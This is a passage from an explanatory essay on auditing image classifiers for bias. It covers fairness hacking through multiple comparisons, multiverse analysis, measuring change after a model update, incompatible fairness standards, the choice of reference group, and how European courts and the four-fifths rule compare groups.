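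The idea comes from p-hacking, in which a scientist tries different analyses until one is statistically significant. Unlike that scientist, a company that audits its own product usually wants to find no significant gap, though a critic of the company may want to find one.

A critic can find one by testing enough groups or labels. At the usual 5 percent level, each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no real gap. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is

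1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

With 364 concepts, about 18 would show a significant gap by chance. Meding and Hagendorff illustrate the problem with 100 imaginary people who each have 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. About 50 of those attributes should show a significant gap, even though none is related to the algorithm's errors. Meding and Hagendorff also demonstrate both kinds of hacking on real data, including a medical survey with 134 yes-or-no attributes.

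The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect. For 364 concepts, a gap would have to be nearly twice as large as without the correction to count as significant.

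The correction can also help a company hide a gap. Suppose a classifier's gap between women and men has a p-value of 0.004. The gap is significant in an audit with ten comparisons, where the limit is 0.005, but not in one with 20. The company could therefore add ten attributes that nobody is worried about to the smaller audit, such as whether people wear a watch, and truthfully report that no gap was significant after correction.

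### Running every combination

Multiverse analysis shows how much an audit's result depends on arbitrary choices. The auditor lists every decision in the audit and the defensible options for each, runs the audit with every combination, and reports the full range of results. The auditor can then see which decisions changed the result most. Psychologists developed the method after many published findings in their field failed to replicate.

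Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it for testing algorithms. Their case study used US census data, not pictures, to predict whether people with low incomes have public health insurance. They measured bias by the equalized odds difference, which for two groups is the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates.

One part of the study varied nine decisions about how to build the model, which gave 61,440 combinations. Another part varied only how to score a finished model. The scoring either compared each race separately or compared the majority with all minorities together, either kept or left out certain subgroups, and used either everyone or one of six subsets, such as only people in Los Angeles or only US citizens. These choices gave 28 ways (2 × 2 × 7) to score the same predictions, and they produced very different results.

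Merging groups can by itself shrink the measured gap. Suppose the true positive rate is 80 percent for White people, 90 percent for Asian people and 60 percent for Black people. The largest gap is 30 points. If the auditor merges Asian and Black people into one group, and the two are equally numerous, their joint rate is 75 percent and the gap with White people is 5 points.

An auditor of image classifiers could measure the gap under all 36 combinations of three thresholds, three metrics, two ways of dividing skin tones and two collections of pictures. A gap in the same direction in nearly all of them would be hard to dismiss as the product of one convenient choice. The 36 results would not be independent evidence, though, because many of them use the same pictures. If both collections show women mostly in close-up, every combination will share that flaw.

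The method also relies on the auditor to decide which options are defensible. A company could fill the list with lenient options so that a serious gap appears in only a few combinations. But readers can object to the list because it shows them the alternatives that a single published score would leave out.

### Before and after an update

Developers often replace a model and want to know whether the new version is fairer. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, tested how reliably an audit can answer this. They simulated models that developers updated over ten periods and compared each with an original model that stayed the same. Both models classified the same new cases, so differences between samples could not explain a change. The measure was

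change = size of the updated model's gap − size of the original model's gap

averaged over the periods, where a negative number means that updating reduced the gap.

Chance distorts this measure because the size of a gap cannot be negative. Even if two groups have the same true error rate, a sample will show a small gap in one direction or the other, and these errors don't cancel out when the direction is ignored. In one example, the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With 500 relevant cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, the audit will on average overstate the original model's gap by 1.99 points and the updated model's by only 0.04, so it will report an increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but does not reduce this understatement.

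The method for calculating the margin of error also matters. Ceross and Zhu used the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the audit's data and recalculates the result each time. The percentile method takes the middle 95 percent of those results as the interval. The basic method flips that interval around the estimate, which changes its position but not its width. The table shows the results of 2,000 simulated audits of true positive rates. To count as finding an increase or a reduction, an audit had to show a change of more than half a percentage point.

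| | Percentile method | Basic method |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| No conclusion | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic method gave almost five times as many correct conclusions as the percentile method from the same data, but 14 times as many wrong ones. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that the gap had shrunk, when it had not or had shrunk too little to count. In one audit, the gap had grown by 2.1 points, but the estimate showed a fall of 1.9 points. The percentile method gave no conclusion, while the basic method indicated a reduction. Neither method was always better, since the basic method's intervals contained the true change more often in some other simulations.

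A real reduction in the gap between groups can also come with more errors for one of them. In an example based on US census records of employment, updating the model reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 points when each record counted equally, but it raised the false positive rate for Black people by 0.56 points. When the researchers weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the gap grew by 0.53 points, although the predictions had not changed.

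These problems mostly matter for small changes. After Gender Shades, the classifiers of the companies it named improved on darker-skinned women by far more than chance or a different type of interval could explain. A change of a point or two between versions of a model needs much more careful interpretation.

### Which safeguards work?

Preregistration means publishing the plan of an audit before anyone sees the results. The plan should fix the groups, labels, metric, threshold and smallest gap that would matter. This works well against hacking within a metric, because readers would notice if attributes were added or removed later. It is less effective against hacking between metrics, because a company can test its model privately, find a metric that makes it look fair, and then register an audit that uses that metric. Meding and Hagendorff describe defences against hacking between metrics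 as still at an early stage.

Intervals help most when an audit reports no significant gap. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ pictures, an approximate 95 percent interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If a classifier misses 14 percent of female doctors and 10 percent of male doctors, with 200 pictures of each, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from −2.4 to 10.4 points. The gap is not significant, but the data are also consistent with a gap of 10 points, so the test does not show that the classifier is unbiased. With 2,000 pictures of each, the interval runs from 2.0 to 6.0 points. Meding and Hagendorff note that very few studies of fairness report intervals. An auditor who reports them should choose the method in advance, given what Ceross and Zhu found.

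The simplest safeguard, and probably the most useful, is to publish each group's true and false positive rates with the number of pictures used to calculate them. Readers can then calculate accuracy, precision at any prevalence, and whichever gap or ratio they prefer. They can also see whether a gap closed because one group's results improved or the other's got worse. To try other thresholds, they would also need the classifier's scores. The group figures in Gender Shades were detailed enough to show that the labels of two measures had apparently been swapped.

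## When does a measured difference count as bias?

A measured difference counts as bias if it violates a fairness standard that suits how people use the classifier. Nobody can determine the right standard by calculation. Researchers and courts use several, and a classifier can meet one and fail another. Some of the most popular standards conflict, so a classifier can meet them all only in special cases.

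### Five standards for one tagger

Suppose an auditor runs an image tagger on pictures of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, all nurses or doctors at a hospital. The numbers are invented.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 600 | 200 |
| Doctors | 400 | 800 |
| Nurses tagged "nurse" | 540 | 180 |
| Doctors tagged "nurse" | 40 | 80 |
| Everyone tagged "nurse" | 580 | 260 |

The tagger gives "nurse" to more than twice as many women as men. Suppose also that annotators who described the same pictures wrote "nurse" for 585 women and 255 men. The next table applies five standards to this example.

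| Standard | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | The tagger recognises 90 percent of nurses and mislabels 10 percent of doctors in both groups | Pass |
| Equal label rates | 58 percent of women and 26 percent of men receive the tag | Fail, too many women |
| Agreement with the population | 69 percent of the people tagged "nurse" are women, compared with about 87 percent of US nurses | Fail, too few women |
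| Agreement with human descriptions | The tagger's totals are within five pictures of the annotators' | Pass |
| No specified harm | 40 female doctors receive the tag "nurse" | Fail |

Equal error rates are the easiest standard to defend here because each picture has a correct answer. Under this standard, two people with the same job should face the same risk of a mistake.

Equal label rates would require a much less accurate tagger, because giving the tag to 580 men would mean mislabeling at least 380 male doctors. Equal rates make more sense as a standard for a label such as "beautiful", where there is no correct answer to compare the gap with.

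The third standard partly tests the picture collection, because women are 75 percent of the nurses in it and even a perfect tagger would fall short of 87 percent. The fourth standard's weakness is that annotators' labels can reflect the same stereotypes as the tagger's.

The last standard treats identical mistakes differently. The tagger also labels 80 male doctors as nurses, but only the mistakes about women repeat the old assumption that a woman in a hospital must be a nurse. An auditor who uses this standard has to list the harms in advance, and Katzman and colleagues think nobody could list them all.

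### Standards that cannot hold together

The tagger's precision is 93 percent for women and 69 percent for men, so a man tagged "nurse" is much more likely to be a doctor. The developer might want to equalise precision as well as error rates. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that shows why this fails. With p for prevalence, it can be written as

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

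Suppose the developer keeps the true positive rate at 90 percent and brings precision to 90 percent for both groups. The false positive rates must then be

women: 0.6 / 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.9 × 0.9 = 15 percent

men: 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.5 percent

Female doctors would be six times as likely as male doctors to be called nurses. As long as the tagger recognises some nurses and mislabels some doctors, all three measures can match only if nurses make up the same share of both groups.

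Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of White defendants as high risk. Journalists at ProPublica presented this gap as racial bias. Other researchers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova's figures support both claims. They imply that, among defendants rated high risk, about 62 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants reoffended.

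Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. For the tagger, their three conditions are:

- Of the women with a score of 0.7, 70 percent are nurses, and the same goes for men and for every other score. This is called calibration.
- Female and male nurses have the same average score.
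- Female and male doctors have the same average score.

All three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or if nurses make up the same share of both groups. They can all hold approximately only if one of those conditions holds approximately. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to human judgement too.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids this conflict by requiring calibrated scores, but equal error rates only in the labels that a threshold produces from them. The invented tagger could meet both requirements with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone if it gave a score of 0.93 to the women it tags, 0.69 to the men it tags, and low scores to everybody else. But the scores would then depend on the person's gender, and precision would still differ between women and men.

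An auditor can also remove the conflict from a test by collecting pictures in which nurses make up the same share of women and men, but the conflict returns when a customer uses the tagger on a collection where those shares differ.

Someone therefore has to decide which standard matters most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties this choice to the decision the output will inform. Equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while equal false positive rates may matter most for a decision to detain someone. Calibration matters most for a score that a doctor reads and acts on.

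*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt them is that a group's rate depends on how many borderline cases it contains. If more of the female doctors wore scrubs like the nurses', their false positive rate would rise even if the tagger treated similar pictures alike.

### Which group is the reference?

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a free audit tool that divides each group's rate by that of a reference group. The user can choose the largest group, the group with the lowest rate or a historically favoured group as the reference, and sets how far the ratio may differ from 1. Under the "80% rule", the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

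Suppose a nudity filter wrongly flags 2 percent of the pictures of group A, 4 percent of those of group B and 5 percent of those of group C. Group B is the largest, and group C has historically been favoured.

| | False positive rate | Ratio to the largest group (B) | Ratio to the lowest rate (A) | Ratio to the favoured group (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Group B | 4% | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
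| Group C | 5% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1 |

Group C has the most false flags, but its ratio is just within the limit when B is the reference, twice the limit when A is, and 1 by definition when C is. A historically favoured group can easily have the most errors. For example, the sexual-content filters described earlier wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people most often.

Group A falls outside the band in two columns because it has too few errors. A developer could bring it into the band by wrongly flagging more of its pictures, but that wouldn't help anyone.

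The lowest error rate among the groups is usually the best reference for an image classifier, because it shows how well the system already works for some people. A small group can have the lowest rate by luck, so the auditor should require a minimum number of pictures per group. Using the largest group as the reference gives a steadier figure but makes the classifier's treatment of the majority the norm.

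A model can also be compared with current practice. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that a US city planned to use to choose 150 people for help in staying out of jail. Among the people the model did not choose, it should have chosen 5.6 percent of the Black people, 4.4 percent of the Hispanic people and 3.5 percent of the White people. With White people as the reference, the ratios are 1.6 and 1.26, both outside the band. But the city's existing method was more biased, and rejecting the model because of these figures would have left that method in place.

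Before the tool's release, data scientists and policymakers who tried it complained that it had too many measures and no guidance on choosing one. Saleiro and colleagues worked with policymakers on a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a measure. One question is whether the action will help or hurt the people the model selects. If the action helps, the user should look at who was missed, and if it hurts, at who was wrongly selected.

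### How European courts choose a comparison

Courts have had to choose comparison groups for decades. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell explain in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) that a claimant must show a harm that falls mainly on a protected group and is out of proportion to what others in a similar situation experience. A measured difference does not settle the case, because the other side can defend the rule as a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

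Judges usually draw both of the groups they compare from the people the disputed rule covers. The EU's Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany. Figures from Bavaria were enough for a rule that covered only Bavarian civil servants. Wachter and colleagues note that the reach of a company such as Google is much harder to define. An auditor of a tagger sold worldwide has the same problem when choosing whose pictures to test.

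The Court also does not always accept a substitute for a protected group. In a Danish case about extra identity checks for a car loan, it refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth. By that reasoning, NIST's age estimation results by region of birth would not by themselves show a gap between ethnic groups.

The best-known case on comparing statistics began when Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in Britain in 1991, after about 15 months. Only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal, and fewer women than men had worked that long. The Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that the best approach was to compare the shares of men who could and could not meet the requirement with the same shares of women. It left national courts to judge whether the gap was large enough to indicate discrimination.

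In 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women qualified, so women's rate was 89 percent of men's. Since 31.1 percent of women and 22.6 percent of men did not qualify, women were also almost 1.4 times as likely to be excluded. The first British court to rule on the figures found the gap too small to count, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

The House of Lords gave the final ruling in *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000). By then the Court of Justice had indicated that the 1985 gap did not look considerable on its own, but that a smaller gap might count if it persisted. The gap had stayed between 7 and 9 percentage points every year until 1991. Three of the five judges found this considerable. One of them, Lord Nicholls, called the figures borderline and wrote that "different minds may reach different conclusions". The women still lost, because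 those three judges accepted the government's argument that the rule was meant to encourage hiring.

Whether a gap persists could matter in audits too. A two-point gap in one test may be due to chance, but the same gap in eight successive versions of a product is hard to dismiss as noise.

Wachter and colleagues show that the Court of Justice has not followed its own advice consistently. In Seymour-Smith it explicitly considered only the people who qualified. In other cases it considered only those who lost out, for example by noting that 87 percent of the part-time workers affected by a promotion rule were women. The Court also has no fixed threshold, and its judgments use phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more".

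The Court's treatment of intersectional groups is a bigger problem for image audits. In 2016 it held that a pension rule could not discriminate on the combination of age and sexual orientation if it did not discriminate on either alone. Suppose a classifier fails on darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men but works on lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men, and all four groups are the same size. It would show no gap by gender or by skin type, so a discrimination claim based on the combination would probably fail.

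Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard statistic for such cases. It compares a group's share of the people who lose out with its share of those who don't, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant way. Suppose the tag "nurse" counts as the disadvantage. Women are 69 percent of the people the invented tagger gave it to and 36 percent of the rest. The disparity disappears when the auditor compares people with the same job, because women are 75 percent of both tagged and untagged nurses, and a third of both tagged and untagged doctors. A judge would still have to decide whether that is the right comparison.

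### The four-fifths rule

As a rule of thumb, US federal guidelines on hiring from 1978 treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. This fixes the reference group, but the result still depends on which outcome is counted. In Seymour-Smith, women's rate of qualifying was 89 percent of men's, which would pass, but the same data would fail if the outcome were exclusion, because men's rate of being excluded was 73 percent of women's.

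The rule concerns who gets selected, so auditors who apply it to error rates, as Aequitas allows, are using it beyond its original purpose. It also does not test whether the right people were selected.

Both bodies of law apply to image classifiers mainly when somebody uses one to make a decision about a person, such as when an employer scores applicants' photographs. Outside work, EU protection depends on the group. The rules on race also cover education, goods and services, while those on sex cover goods and services but exclude media content and advertising. For age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, the EU directives cover only the workplace, though many countries go further. A photo app that tags women by their looks and men by their jobs does not deny anyone a job or a service, so a claim under these laws would be difficult.

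### When equal results mislead

Equal results can hide a failure when a disease is harder to see in one group's scans. Suppose the best possible classifier would miss 5 percent of cases in one group and 15 percent in the other. If a classifier misses 15 percent in both, then for every 100 cases in the first group, it misses 10 more than the best classifier would.

Pfohl and colleagues show that this is a general problem, even with unlimited data that represent everybody. The best possible model has equal true and false positive rates across groups in only one of the situations they study. In that situation, the groups differ in how common the label is, but positive cases look the same in every group, and so do negative cases. The model must also make no use of the group. Pictures of people rarely fit this situation, since a photograph of a female nurse usually differs from one of a male nurse.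 An auditor should therefore expect some gap even from an excellent classifier, and ask how much of it could be avoided.

One way to find out is to give the model each person's group, or to train a separate model for each group, and see whether the results improve. When Pfohl and colleagues did this with US census data, using people's race improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly every group.

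They also propose a controlled comparison. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 percent of bright pictures and 75 percent of dim ones, whoever is in them. If 90 percent of one group's pictures are bright, its accuracy is 93 percent. If only half of the other group's are, its accuracy is 85 percent. The auditor reweights the whole collection to match the second group's mix of bright and dim pictures:

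0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 75 = 85 percent

This equals the second group's accuracy, so lighting explains the gap. That doesn't excuse the gap, because the developer may have trained the classifier on too few dim pictures. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish a model poorly trained in this way from one that faces harder cases. They tested the method on simulated data and census records, so its performance on images is unknown.

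Sometimes later events settle the question. The rapid improvements after Gender Shades, for example, showed that most of the original gap was avoidable.

### Who should choose?

There is a good case for letting the people affected choose what to compare, because they know about harms that an outside auditor may miss. Katzman and colleagues mention a tagger that labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume", and one that names dishes from rich countries but tags those from poorer countries simply as "food". When the social network Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities. Members of those communities would have been well placed to suggest testing for this in advance.

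But affected people don't all want the same thing. A blind user may want a picture's tags to include the gender of everyone in it, while someone in the picture may want their gender left out. Somebody also has to decide who speaks for a group, and a company could invite only the critics least likely to object.

Fixed standards make products comparable and leave less room for manipulation. Wachter and colleagues fear that flexible rules let people who want to discriminate design systems around whichever measure suits them, which is the legal counterpart of fairness hacking. But a fixed standard can detect only the problems its authors foresaw; the four-fifths rule, for example, would not have flagged the word "costume".

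Wachter and colleagues would standardise the evidence and leave its interpretation to judges. A similar division would suit image audits. Every audit would follow the same plan, set in advance, and publish the same error rates by group. Affected people would add their own comparisons and help decide which gaps matter. Some disputes would remain, but a company could not choose both what to measure and how to interpret the result.

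### Classifiers that should not exist

Some critics object to certain classifiers even when their errors are equal across groups. The objections to guessing gender from appearance, for example, also apply to a classifier that does equally well on every skin type. Katzman and colleagues think no system can apply gender tags perfectly, so they treat it as a warning sign if one appears to. They add that such tags can expose people to violence, surveillance or the loss of a job by making them more visible.

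Better performance can increase the harm a classifier does. If a government used a classifier to pick out members of a persecuted minority, raising its true positive rate for that minority would help the government persecute them. The change could still count as progress under every standard based on equal performance.

The objection is strongest for labels such as "trustworthy" or "criminal", which no photograph of a face can justify. It is weaker where removing a label also has drawbacks, as with gender labels for blind users. Naming a group can draw attention to an injustice, and a platform needs some way to find pornography that demeans women in order to remove it.

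An auditor should raise this objection before measuring anything, because a report of equal error rates can help sell a classifier that nobody should use. The auditor can do this only if the terms of the audit allow them to recommend withdrawing the product.
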